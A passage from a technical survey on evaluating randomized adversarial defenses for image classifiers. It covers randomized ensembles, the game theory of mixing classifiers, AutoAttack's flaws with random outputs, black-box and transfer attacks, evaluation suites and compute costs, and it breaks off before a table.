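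Restarts did not help adaptive PGD. Accuracy under attack rose from 61.10% to 62.80% with a random start, and to 62.95% with the best of ten restarts. The attack picked the restart with the highest average loss, but that restart may not fool the most networks, as the example with perpendicular gradients showed.

The second network was the weak point. It resisted attacks on the first network well, but PGD aimed at the second network itself reduced its accuracy to zero. This alone was enough to rule out the 61.10%. The first network had a probability of about 0.9. On the 54.34% of images where PGD fools it, an attacker can use that change and leave the ensemble with at most 10% accuracy. On the rest, the attacker can fool the second network instead, which leaves at most 90%. Average accuracy is therefore at most

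$$0.5434 \times 0.1 + 0.4566 \times 0.9 = 46.5\%.$$

An evaluator can run this check on any randomized ensemble by attacking each member separately, scoring every resulting image on the whole ensemble and keeping the lowest score. Keeping the lowest score is fair here because the scores are exact, not estimated from a few random draws.

The same check shows that ARC can miss good attacks too. On SVHN at ε = 8/255, ARC left the BAT ensemble with 52.01% accuracy, but it reduced the first network to 49.01% and the second to zero when it attacked each alone. The ensemble uses the first network with a probability of about 0.9, so separate attacks would leave it with at most 49.2% accuracy.

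Attacking each network separately is not always enough, however. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, which makes networks vulnerable to different changes. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks designed for the others but almost none designed for itself. An attack that fooled only one of the three at a time would leave 67% accuracy. Adaptive PGD left 43.36%, and ARC left 14.88%, which is possible only if a single change often fools all three. The networks' resistance to each other's attacks did not protect them from an attack on all three together.

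### The game between attacker and classifier

BAT's failure leaves open whether randomized ensembles can help in principle. We can study this question with game theory. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses how to alter each input. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

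A defender with two networks that no single perturbation can fool at once should choose between them at random, as long as the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the defender draws a network. The same reasoning applies in matching pennies, where two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the other's choice wins, so the game has no equilibrium unless both players randomize.

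Pinot and colleagues study a two-class game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input it alters or for the average size of its changes. This attacker only moves inputs that are close enough to the boundary to cross it. The defender's best reply is to change its labels near the boundary, but then the original attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium in which both sides are deterministic.

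Pinot and colleagues also prove that, for any deterministic classifier h₁, some mixture does better in this game. The defender finds the best attack on h₁, then the classifier h₂ that performs best against that attack, and mixes the two, using h₁ with a probability close enough to 1. The proof assumes that the attacker does not randomize, but this makes no difference, because an attacker who knows the mixture always has a best single change for each input. The penalty matters more, because without it the attacker has no reason to leave any input unchanged, and Pinot and colleagues show that a deterministic equilibrium can then exist. In their example, two classes have bell-shaped distributions on a line. The attacker moves every input toward the other class, and the best threshold stays where it was.

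Standard robust accuracy has no such penalty, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. BAT also differs from the theorem's setting because it uses PGD in place of the best attack and ordinary training in place of the best reply.

### How much mixing can help

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) dropped the penalty and asked what any given set of classifiers can achieve. Their results hold for any number of classes and any kind of classifier, and assume an attacker who finds the best change for every input and commits to it before the defender draws a classifier.

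Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of two networks, meaning the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool each one. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either network, but not both with the same change. If P > |η₁ − η₂|, the best choice is to use each network half the time, which gives a risk of

$$\frac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P).$$

Otherwise the defender should always use the better network. For example, two networks that each have a risk of 50%, with a P of 20%, give a combined risk of 40%. No other probabilities can be the unique best choice, so BAT's 90 to 10 split should have looked suspicious. Its evaluators had chosen that split because it did best under adaptive PGD.

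The condition is hard to meet when one network is not robust at all. With ARC's figures for BAT on CIFAR-10, η₁ is 57.6% and η₂ is 100%, so P would have to exceed 42.4%. Almost three quarters of the images on which the first network is vulnerable would have to resist every joint attack. Even then, the ensemble's accuracy could not exceed 50%, because an attacker can always fool the second network, which the defense would use half the time.

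For M networks, sorted from lowest to highest risk, the risk η of the randomized ensemble lies between

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta \;\le\; \eta_M.$$

The upper limit means that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, which isn't guaranteed for a deterministic ensemble that averages logits. The lower limit is optimistic because, in practice, a change that fools one network often fools others. Four networks that each have a risk of 50% could in theory reach 12.5% as an ensemble, but only if no change fooled more than one of them.

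Guided by these results, Dbouk and Shanbhag designed BARRE, which trains each new network on attacks against the whole ensemble, including the new network. This keeps every member reasonably robust. They compared BARRE with random sampling from networks adversarially trained from different random starting weights. All accuracies are for CIFAR-10 under ARC at ε = 8/255.

| Architecture | Members | One network | Independent networks | BARRE |
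|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

These gains are much smaller than BAT's apparent 15 points, but more believable. Most of the improvement comes from sampling independently trained networks, and BARRE adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points. With four members, BARRE came within 0.1 points of MRBoost, a deterministic ensemble that runs all four networks. MRBoost was up to 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images, however. The evaluation's main weakness is relying on ARC alone, since the SVHN result shows that ARC does not always find the best change.

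The gains also shrink if the attacker can resubmit an image until the defense picks a network that the image fools. With four equally likely networks, the defense has a 94% chance of picking any given one at least once in ten tries. After many tries, the ensemble is robust only on images where no member can be fooled, so it is no more robust than its weakest member.

### When a deterministic classifier does as well

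Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the two-network result to any mixture of classifiers. For each input, they add up the probabilities of all members that an attacker can fool individually, then subtract the largest total probability that a single change can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap. If two equally likely networks are both vulnerable but never to the same change, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For any mixture,

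$$\text{risk of the mixture} = \text{average risk of its members} - \text{average gap}.$$

An attacker who knew which member the defense would pick could raise the defense's risk to the average of its members' risks. The average gap is therefore exactly the protection gained by keeping the draw secret. Nobody has managed to measure this protection for diffusion purification.

A mixture has a lower risk than every classifier in the set it was built from if and only if its average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and the lowest risk in the set. In one of the paper's examples, which has four data points, every straight-line classifier has a risk of at least 1/3, but an equal mixture of two has a risk of 1/4.

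That comparison is limited to straight lines. If there are only two classes and the defender may use any deterministic classifier, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. With two equally likely networks, for example, the defender could build one classifier that answers "cat" if either network does and another that answers "cat" only if both do. On a cat image where each network is vulnerable but never to the same change, the first classifier is always right and an attacker can always fool the second. On a similar dog image, the reverse is true. The average risk of the two classifiers equals the risk of the mixture on every image, so at least one of them must be as good as the mixture overall.

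With more networks, the same argument gives a weighted vote that answers "cat" when the total probability of the networks in favor reaches a threshold, which may differ from one half. For defenses that add noise to the input, the argument gives a slightly generalized form of randomized smoothing. The paper also shows that mixing cannot help if the original set of classifiers already contains their "either" and "both" combinations. The set of straight lines does not contain these combinations, and the set of networks of a fixed size may not either.

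The result for two classes does not carry over to three. Suppose three equally likely images each come from a different class, and the regions an attacker can reach from them overlap in pairs but never all three at once. In each overlap, a deterministic classifier has to pick one of two classes, so it can be robust on only one image, for an accuracy of 1/3. A randomized classifier can choose between the two classes with equal probability in each overlap. It is then right at least half the time on every image, for an accuracy of 1/2.

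In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) identified three structural conditions that a dataset must meet before randomization can help. They also constructed several theoretical datasets, each with a discrete set of inputs, where randomization significantly lowers the best achievable risk. The advantage also requires images from different classes to lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other. If none do, a deterministic classifier can in principle classify every attacked image correctly.

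Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, found a similar advantage in a related problem, where people alter their own data to get a better decision. The best randomized classifier was sometimes more accurate than the best deterministic one. It was never less accurate, because a deterministic classifier is a randomized one that always makes the same choice.

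### Choosing the deterministic baseline

The theory supports different baselines for different claims. If designers claim more robustness for the same computation per prediction, the natural baseline is one adversarially trained network of the same size, attacked with the same method. Comparing the ensemble with independently trained networks, sampled at random, then shows how much a special training method adds. Dbouk and Shanbhag recommended this second baseline in 2022, when they found that even eight such networks improved robust accuracy by less than three percentage points under ℓ2 attacks.

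To support a claim that randomness itself improves robustness, an evaluator needs to compare the randomized ensemble with a deterministic ensemble of the same networks, even though the deterministic one takes M times as much computation. With two classes, some weighted vote always matches the randomized ensemble. With more classes, the guarantee is weaker. If no attack can raise the chance of a wrong label on an image to one half, a majority vote is always right on that image, so the share of images on which an attacker can fool the vote is at most twice the randomized ensemble's risk. BARRE's risk is about 50%, which makes this bound about 100% and therefore uninformative, so the evaluator has to attack the vote directly. For defenses that add noise to the input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to construct a deterministic version that retains the original's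 performance.

A deterministic ensemble may itself be a poor use of computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a single larger network with adversarial training can match MRBoost's robustness with the same computation per prediction. A randomized ensemble that matches MRBoost with a quarter of the computation should therefore also be compared with the best single network that uses no more computation than the randomized ensemble.

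## Which attacks to run together

No attack is the strongest on every defense, or even on every image, so evaluators run several and combine the results. For example, ARC lowered one randomized ensemble's accuracy by 20 points more than PGD did, but on another dataset, attacking the two members separately would have lowered accuracy more than ARC did. The usual rule for combining results works for deterministic classifiers but gives wrong scores for randomized ones.

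### Keeping the worst result for each image

For a deterministic classifier f, an image counts as broken if any attack in the suite makes f mislabel it. If δ_{a,j} is the change that attack a found for image j, then over S images

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \min_a \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j + \delta_{a,j}) = y_j\right].$$

The combined score can be much lower than any single attack's. If one attack leaves 60% accuracy and another leaves 55%, together they leave between 15% and 55%, depending on how many images both break. Averaging the two scores would instead give 57.5%, and adding weak attacks to the suite would raise the defense's score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) lists such averaging among the flaws of an earlier benchmark called DEEPSEC.

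If an image counts as robust only when it survives every attack, adding a useless attack doesn't change the measured accuracy of a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same image. With a randomized classifier, each extra attack brings another random draw and so another chance of a mistake. Suppose K attacks on an image produce versions that the defense labels correctly with probabilities p₁ to p_K, and the evaluator checks each version once. The image then survives with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K, which shrinks as K grows even if the attacks achieve nothing. Against DiffPure, ten attacks that returned every image unchanged would seem to lower accuracy by 14 points.

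The solution is the same as for restarts, with separate draws for selection and scoring. The evaluator passes each attack's finished image through the defense n times and keeps the one that the defense labeled correctly least often:

$$a_j^* = \arg\min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j + \delta_{a,j}; r_i) = y_j\right]$$

The evaluator then scores that one image with new draws. Suppose two attacks produce images with p = 0.3 and p = 0.6. With one selection draw each and ties broken at random, the evaluator picks the weaker image 35% of the time, compared with about 2% with 20 draws each. A wrong pick makes the score too high, so it is worth using more draws for the selection.

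Scoring the selected candidate on the same random draws used to select it makes the score too low on average. If five candidates all have p = 0.5, the lowest of their five scores over 20 draws averages about 0.37.

### AutoAttack's two versions

AutoAttack became popular because it combines several attacks and leaves the user almost nothing to tune. The standard version runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the ones before it:

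1. APGD, the version of PGD with adaptive step sizes, using the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It adds random square patches and keeps those that make the classifier less confident in the right answer.

If z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, the DLR loss is

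$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying all the logits by ten can shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy almost to zero, but it doesn't change this ratio. The second attack can therefore work on an overconfident network where the first stalls.

APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. It halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it has stopped finding higher losses at the current step size. Randomness can disrupt both rules. When noise dominates the loss, about half of the steps will seem to raise it whatever the attack does, so APGD halves the step size at every checkpoint, and the "best" image may only have had a favorable random draw. APGD can still be strong against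 a randomized defense. Du and colleagues used it to get some of the lowest scores for DiffPure.

AutoAttack's version for randomized classifiers, called "rand", keeps only the two APGD attacks. It runs each without restarts and averages the gradient over 20 draws at each step, which takes 4,000 gradients per image at the default 100 steps. Users have to select this version. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) point out in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that when AutoAttack detects randomness, it only prints a warning, which is easy to miss, and continues with the attacks the user chose.

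### Stopping at the first mistake

Both versions of AutoAttack stop working on an image after one misclassification. With a randomized defense, this causes two errors in opposite directions. AutoAttack's own count of surviving images is too low, because some images are misclassified only on an unlucky draw. Scoring the saved images again gives an accuracy that is too high, because the search may have stopped long before it found a change that fools most draws.

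AutoAttack also discards effective adversarial examples by chance. It checks each attack's result once, and if the defense labels it correctly, AutoAttack keeps the unaltered image. Suppose a defense always labels unaltered images correctly, and each of the two APGD attacks finds a change that lowers the chance of a correct label to 50%. An image then has a 25% chance of passing both checks, so AutoAttack reports 25% accuracy. Three quarters of the images it saves are attacked and one quarter are originals. Scoring the saved images again gives 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 62.5%, whereas the true average accuracy under either attack is 50%.

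Liu and colleagues found this flaw while trying to explain why, as DiffPure's designers had noticed, the randomized version sometimes left higher accuracy than the standard one. Their correction classifies each candidate image 20 times and keeps the one classified correctly least often. They compared both versions with PGD (20 steps, ten draws) on three diffusion purifiers for CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255.

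| Purifier | AutoAttack as published | AutoAttack corrected | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, and by 0.6 to 6.5 points under ℓ2 attacks. So on these defenses, keeping weak examples affected measured accuracy more than counting lucky mistakes did. If the final score also came from the 20 classifications, the corrected figures are a little too low.

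PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws lowered DiffPure's accuracy by seven points more than AutoAttack did, even after AutoAttack's bookkeeping was corrected. Both attacks use 4,000 gradients per image at default settings.

The measured benefit of Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning also depended on the attack. Fine-tuning raised DiffPure's accuracy by more than six points under both 20-step and 200-step PGD, but by only 2.0 points under the corrected AutoAttack. The 200-step PGD was the strongest of the three attacks both before and after fine-tuning. An evaluator comparing two defenses should use the result of the strongest attack on each, even if the attacks differ.

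### Why RobustBench left randomized classifiers out

In 2021, RobustBench accepted only classifiers that give the same answer every time. Croce and colleagues argued that randomness adds variance to the attacker's gradient estimates, with or without access to the weights, which makes standard attacks much less effective. They noted that EOT is often effective against randomized defenses but sometimes not enough, and that robust accuracy has a different meaning when the label can change between runs. They acknowledged that randomness can improve robustness and provide certificates, but preferred a reliable ranking to one open to every defense. The leaderboard also excluded classifiers whose gradients are zero and those that run an optimization loop for each prediction.

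Croce and colleagues promised to lift these restrictions once there was a reliable standard test. The ban on randomness apparently still stood in 2024, when Boytsov and colleagues wrote that RobustBench does not accept randomized models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, uses RobustBench scores only as context for its own randomized defense, because those scores come from deterministic classifiers tested with a different version of AutoAttack.

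Even for classifiers that meet the conditions, RobustBench does not treat AutoAttack's result as final. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboard shows lower scores from other attacks next to AutoAttack's. One sign of an unreliable result is that Square Attack breaks many images that the gradient attacks missed. This happened with k-winners-take-all, the deterministic defense with discontinuous output. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.40% when Square Attack was run with 30 restarts instead of one.

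### A randomized ensemble that AutoAttack could not break

Boytsov and colleagues built a defense that shows how badly AutoAttack can fail. They put a small denoising network in front of an image classifier and trained only the denoising network, using adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. This network hardly changes the image. It is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow, so nothing in its design suggests gradient masking. The randomized version of the defense picks one of three such networks for each prediction.

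Their most extreme result came from classifiers first adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, adding AutoAttack's components one by one. For the ensemble, they used the randomized version's gradient attacks, then added Square Attack.

| Attack | One network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 92.6% | 93.8% |
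| All gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| All gradient attacks and Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Gradient masking made the gradient attacks fail on the single network, but Square Attack exposed the problem because it doesn't use gradients. On the ensemble, the random choice of network also disrupted Square Attack, so every attack in the suite failed. The randomized version of AutoAttack, which doesn't include Square Attack, would have reported 92.4%.

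The transfer attack in the last row worked because the front end leaves images almost unchanged. Boytsov and colleagues removed the front end, ran APGD on the bare classifier and submitted the resulting images to the full defense. A form of BPDA, which takes the gradient from the bare classifier at every step, worked for the same reason. It cut the accuracy of an ensemble without any adversarially trained classifiers to 3%, while APGD with EOT and Square Attack together had cut it only to 70%. Both methods require the evaluator to study the design and identify which part interferes with the attack.

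AutoAttack can work on randomized ensembles when their gradients are usable. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different architectures, without front ends. In one of these ensembles, the members averaged 30% accuracy when PGD attacked each separately. The whole ensemble kept 64% accuracy against PGD without EOT, but only 29% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack's failure in the table therefore required both masked gradients, which stopped the gradient attacks, and randomness, which stopped Square Attack.

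### Attacks that don't use the defense's gradients

Evaluators add black-box attacks to a suite mainly to detect gradient masking. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) explains that a white-box attack that depends on gradients can fail on a classifier where an attack without them succeeds. A classifier that resists white-box attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to black-box ones, whereas a cryptographic system that resists an attacker who knows everything also resists one who knows less.

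Some black-box attacks send the defense many slightly different images and use its class scores as a guide. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe two ways of doing this. Let s(x) be the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which the attacker wants to reduce. The attacker can estimate its gradient from m random directions u_i and a small step μ:

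$$\hat{\nabla} s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s(x + \mu u_i) - s(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Alternatively, the attacker can try a random change and keep it only if the gap shrinks, as Square Attack does.

Both methods depend on small differences between scores, so even a little noise seriously disrupts them. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.028, and dividing by μ = 0.01 raises this to 2.8 in each estimated slope. In a random search, a change that really shrinks the gap by 0.01 will seem to widen it 36% of the time. The search can also get stuck if it stores a score that was unusually low by chance, because it will then reject real improvements that do not beat that score.

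Boytsov and colleagues' results for ordinary networks show how large this effect can be. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 to 1%, but left 76% when the evaluators chose at random among three such networks. PGD with estimated gradients left 3% on the single network and 66% on the ensemble. Ordinary PGD, however, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 2%. A randomized defense that scores 76% under Square Attack may therefore have no robustness to a white-box attacker.

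The attacker can reduce the noise by submitting each image several times and averaging the scores. With 25 submissions per image, the random search in the example makes the wrong decision only 4% of the time, but it needs 25 times as many queries. Javeri and colleagues name averaging and larger query budgets as the main weaknesses of defenses based on random outputs. An evaluator who has the model can run the same attack without a query limit, so a test with Square Attack should average over draws before each decision. The evaluator can also remove the noise by running the attack on a version with fixed draws, as Lucas and colleagues suggest.

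The defense that Javeri and colleagues propose contains no randomness, so averaging would not help against it. It changes the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker can estimate points as far as possible from the useful direction, while limiting the total change and keeping the top label. They also analyze a version that returns the true scores with some probability at each query, and find that attacks become hardest as this probability approaches zero, so mixing in true answers at random would weaken the defense.

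However, like Random Logit Scaling, this defense never changes the top label, so an attack that uses only labels works as well as it would without the defense, though such attacks usually need more queries. They are also a poor test of randomized defenses that can change the label, because many of them use a binary search to find the boundary between two classes, and one random wrong label can send the search into the wrong half. Mahmood and colleagues cite reports that label-only attacks perform badly on randomized models and that a little Gaussian noise is enough to stop query attacks.

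Mahmood and colleagues concentrated on transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it with ordinary gradients and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the defense. In the adaptive form, the attacker first sends training images to the defense and trains the substitute on the labels it returns. The defense's randomness matters less here because the substitute learns from thousands of labels and the attack itself runs on a deterministic network. They tested nine defenses, including BaRT and k-winners-take-all, and seven improved on an undefended network by less than 25%.

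A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness too, because the substitute model may be too different from the defense. Black-box attacks are useful in a suite when they succeed, because their success can show that the white-box attacks were too weak.

### A suite and its checks

A suite for a randomized defense should attack it in several different ways:

- A gradient attack through the whole defense, with EOT and momentum, repeated with at least two losses. One of them should be a margin between logits.
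- Transfer attacks from simplified versions of the defense, such as the bare classifier, a copy with the suspicious component removed, and a separately trained network.
- A query attack that averages over several draws before each decision.
- An attack designed for the type of defense, such as ARC for a randomized ensemble.

The evaluator then picks the strongest example for each image and scores it on new random draws. A subspace grid search on a version of the defense with fixed random draws can find adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed.

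An evaluator can check whether the suite was strong enough by separately increasing the number of steps, draws and restarts. In each case, accuracy should eventually stop falling. For restarts, this requires selecting among them on different draws from those used for scoring.

A much larger perturbation budget should defeat the defense. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same plain gray. The defense then gives every image the same label probabilities, so its average accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes is exactly 10%, however it randomizes. An attack that leaves accuracy above 10% at this budget is weaker than simply turning every image gray. For Boytsov and colleagues' networks with front ends, accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and did not reach zero even at ε = 1, where the attacker could replace the whole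 image.

The relative strength of the attacks is also informative. White-box attacks should normally be stronger. On three adversarially trained networks without front ends, for example, PGD with true gradients left 42% to 53% accuracy, while PGD with estimated gradients left 53% to 65%. With a randomized defense, however, the white-box attack can appear stronger merely because noise has disabled the query attack.

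### Reading one defense's evidence

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* is a useful case because it reports more checks than most papers. Its defense processes the image with a network of coupled oscillators and draws their starting states at random for each prediction. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The paper reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the randomized version of AutoAttack, averaged over five trained models.

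Some of the evidence is good. With five restarts, PGD left 79.8%, 77.9%, 76.5% and 76.1% after 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, so the attack had nearly leveled off, and Square Attack did less damage than PGD. But the transfer attack, which used images made with an ordinary ResNet-50, did better than AutoAttack:

| Attack (ε = 8/255) | Oscillator network without pretraining | Full defense |
|---|---|---|
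| None | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack, randomized version | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| Transfer from ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

An attacker who had never seen the defense lowered accuracy by six points more than one who knew all its weights, so robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%. If every image had a fixed result under each attack, combining the two attacks would leave accuracy between 60.4% and 70.6%, depending on how many images both of them broke. The paper acknowledges that AutoAttack's result is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

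The comparison with the network that had no pretraining is more worrying, because much of the apparent gain from pretraining may come from gradients that are harder to use. Without pretraining, AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than the transfer attack did, as expected. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.7 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.5 under the transfer attack, and part of that 3.5 may reflect the 1.8-point rise in accuracy on unaltered images. A ResNet-50 may also be a poor substitute for the pretrained network, in which case a better substitute would lower accuracy further.

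The paper also claims a 5.3-point lead over the best earlier randomized defense, DiffPure, based on DiffPure's score of 71.29% under AutoAttack. Later attacks lowered DiffPure's score far below that, so this ranking mainly compares how well the defenses resist AutoAttack.

The paper's diagnostics do not include larger budgets or more than 20 draws. More draws may make little difference, because a version without random starting states, trained with slightly different settings, scored 76.81%. If randomness hardly affects the predictions, Square Attack's failure is also stronger evidence than it usually would be. The deterministic version would be better to test, since standard AutoAttack applies to it and an evaluator would not have to work out whether an attack failed because it was weak or because of a lucky draw.

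Other networks from the same paper could supply better transfer attacks. A network with four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones scored 92.06% on unaltered images and 0.03% under AutoAttack. The paper interprets this as robustness that exists only in a narrow range of settings, but the gradients may instead be usable in the four-dimensional network and masked in the two-dimensional one. The paper's tables also list two runs with identical settings that scored 75.85% and 30.13% under AutoAttack. An evaluator could create adversarial examples on the weaker of these two networks and test them on the stronger one. If they fooled it, most of the difference between the two scores would be due to gradient masking.

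## What the defense and the test cost

A full suite of attacks can take thousands of times as much computation as the predictions it tests, so evaluators are tempted to cut it down, and some designers count the computation an attacker needs as part of the protection. But a slow defense is also slow for honest users, and the operator has to run it on every image, attacked or not. A fair comparison therefore needs to include the computation used to run, train and attack the defense, along with the accuracy figures.

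### Three formulas

Suppose a defense takes S preprocessing steps, such as denoising steps, before it runs the classifier, and combines n draws into one prediction. If one step costs c_D and one run of the classifier costs c_F, then

$$C_{\text{predict}} = n\,(S\,c_D + c_F).$$

This counts computation, which largely determines energy use. Latency, the time a user waits, can be much shorter than this count suggests because a graphics processor can run the n draws in parallel, though this takes more memory. The S steps must run one after another because each starts from the result of the previous one.

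Adversarial training computes K attack gradients for each training image and then one more to update the weights. Over E passes through N images, with a cost of c_G per gradient, it costs

$$C_{\text{train}} = E\,N\,(K+1)\,c_G.$$

Ordinary training has K = 0, so training with seven PGD steps takes about eight times as long. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) report in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* that the slowdown is usually 3 to 30 times. If the defense is random and the training attack averages over m draws, K becomes Km.

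The defender trains the model only once. Over 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, seven PGD steps per image add 35 million gradient computations. Each takes roughly as much compute as three forward runs, because the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward one. The extra training therefore takes as much compute as about 105 million forward runs. If a denoising step takes as much compute as a forward run of the classifier, a 100-step purifier uses the same amount after about a million predictions.

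An attack with k steps, m EOT samples per step and r restarts costs, per image,

$$C_{\text{attack}} = k\,m\,r \times 3\,(S\,c_D + c_F).$$

One run of PGD with 200 steps and 20 samples per step takes 4,000 gradients per image. Against a 100-step purifier, those gradients require 400,000 denoising steps forward and 400,000 backward, and gradient checkpointing adds another 400,000 forward. For 512 images, the attack takes about 205 million steps in each direction, excluding the extra forward steps from checkpointing. Scoring each finished image on 50 new draws adds less than half a percent to the total with checkpointing.

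An attack takes 3kmr/n times as much compute as a prediction. The number of defense steps cancels out, so a longer purification chain slows the attack and the prediction by the same factor. More votes can even favor the attacker, who doesn't have to average over as many draws as the defender.

### Cuts that bias the score

Du and colleagues measured 18 minutes per image for their exact attack on DiffPure. At that rate, 510 images take more than six days on one machine, and CIFAR-10's full test set of 10,000 would take four months. Evaluators therefore have to reduce the test somehow, and what they cut can affect the result.

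| Cut | Effect on the measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fewer test images, picked at random | Wider error, no bias |
| Fewer scoring draws, for average accuracy | Wider error, no bias |
| Fewer scoring draws than the attacker has tries | Too high for repeated-try accuracy |
| Fewer votes than the deployed defense uses | Score of a different classifier |
| Fewer attack steps, EOT samples or restarts | Too high |
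| Approximate gradients, or a shorter chain in the attack | Usually too high |

Liu and colleagues' two attacks on DiffPure show the trade-off between attack strength and sample size. They measured 55.96% robust accuracy on 1,024 images with 200 gradients per image, and 48.93% with 4,000. The weaker test has a margin of error of ±3 points, but its result is at least seven points too high, allowing for some noise. The same compute would have covered the stronger test on only 51 images, with a margin of almost ±14 points.

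So the small sample isn't always closer to the true value, but readers can calculate its margin of error from the number of images. They can't tell from the 55.96% alone how biased it is. Adding images to the weaker test would shrink the margin of error without removing the bias. A sensible compromise is to tune the attack on a few dozen images until more steps and samples stop helping, then run it on as many new images as the remaining compute allows.

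Shortening the chain in the attack saves a lot of computation. In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) propose a purifier that draws new noise at every reverse step, and they report an advantage of more than 20 points with sampling ten times as fast. In one of their comparisons, the defense takes 100 denoising steps and the attack takes five, so each gradient needs about a twentieth of the computation that the full chain would need. A chain this short can make the attack much weaker, as Lee and Kim found with DiffPure.

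In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used five steps for both the attack and the defense and varied the share of new noise. Robust accuracy rose steadily with that share, and they conclude that randomness and robustness are almost proportional. As with BaRT, though, noisier gradients could produce the same curve even if the noise added no protection. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to strengthen the attack at each noise level until accuracy stopped falling.

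### When an expensive attack protects anyone

The compute used by the best known attack is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs. Gao and colleagues broke random resizing and padding with 150 times fewer gradients than Athalye and colleagues used, and Du and colleagues' exact attack on DiffPure was stronger and faster than the adjoint attack. If a defense's only strength is that attacks are slow, a better algorithm or a cheaper processor can remove that protection.

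An attacker can also reuse an adversarial example. An advertiser who has found one image that gets past an ad blocker can show it to millions of people. If the defense labels that image correctly with probability p, the advertiser needs 1/(1 − p) submissions on average to get it through, or two at p = 0.5, and doesn't have to compute another gradient.

But cost matters to an attacker who needs a different image each time and earns little from each. At 18 minutes per image, a million images would take 34 years on one machine. If the machine rents for $2 an hour, each image costs 60 cents, which is negligible for someone forging a document to get a large loan but probably too much for a spammer. A limit on queries restricts an attacker more than the cost of computation does, because the service enforces the limit, whereas an attacker can always rent more hardware.

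A designer who wants credit for making attacks need more compute should report the compute per successful image under the known attack that needs the least, and keep that figure separate from robust accuracy. The designer must also report the compute the operator uses to run the defense. The 4,000-gradient attack takes as much compute as 12,000 single-draw predictions. If fewer than one submission in 12,000 is an attack of this kind, the operator uses more compute running the defense than all the attackers together use to break it.

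### Slow defenses and the networks inside them

Many test-time defenses wrap extra computation around a network that is already robust, so the simplest comparison is with that network alone. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, made it for nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on each input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Prediction took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the network alone. All nine papers had reported too high a robust accuracy. Three of the defenses were randomized, and these are their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

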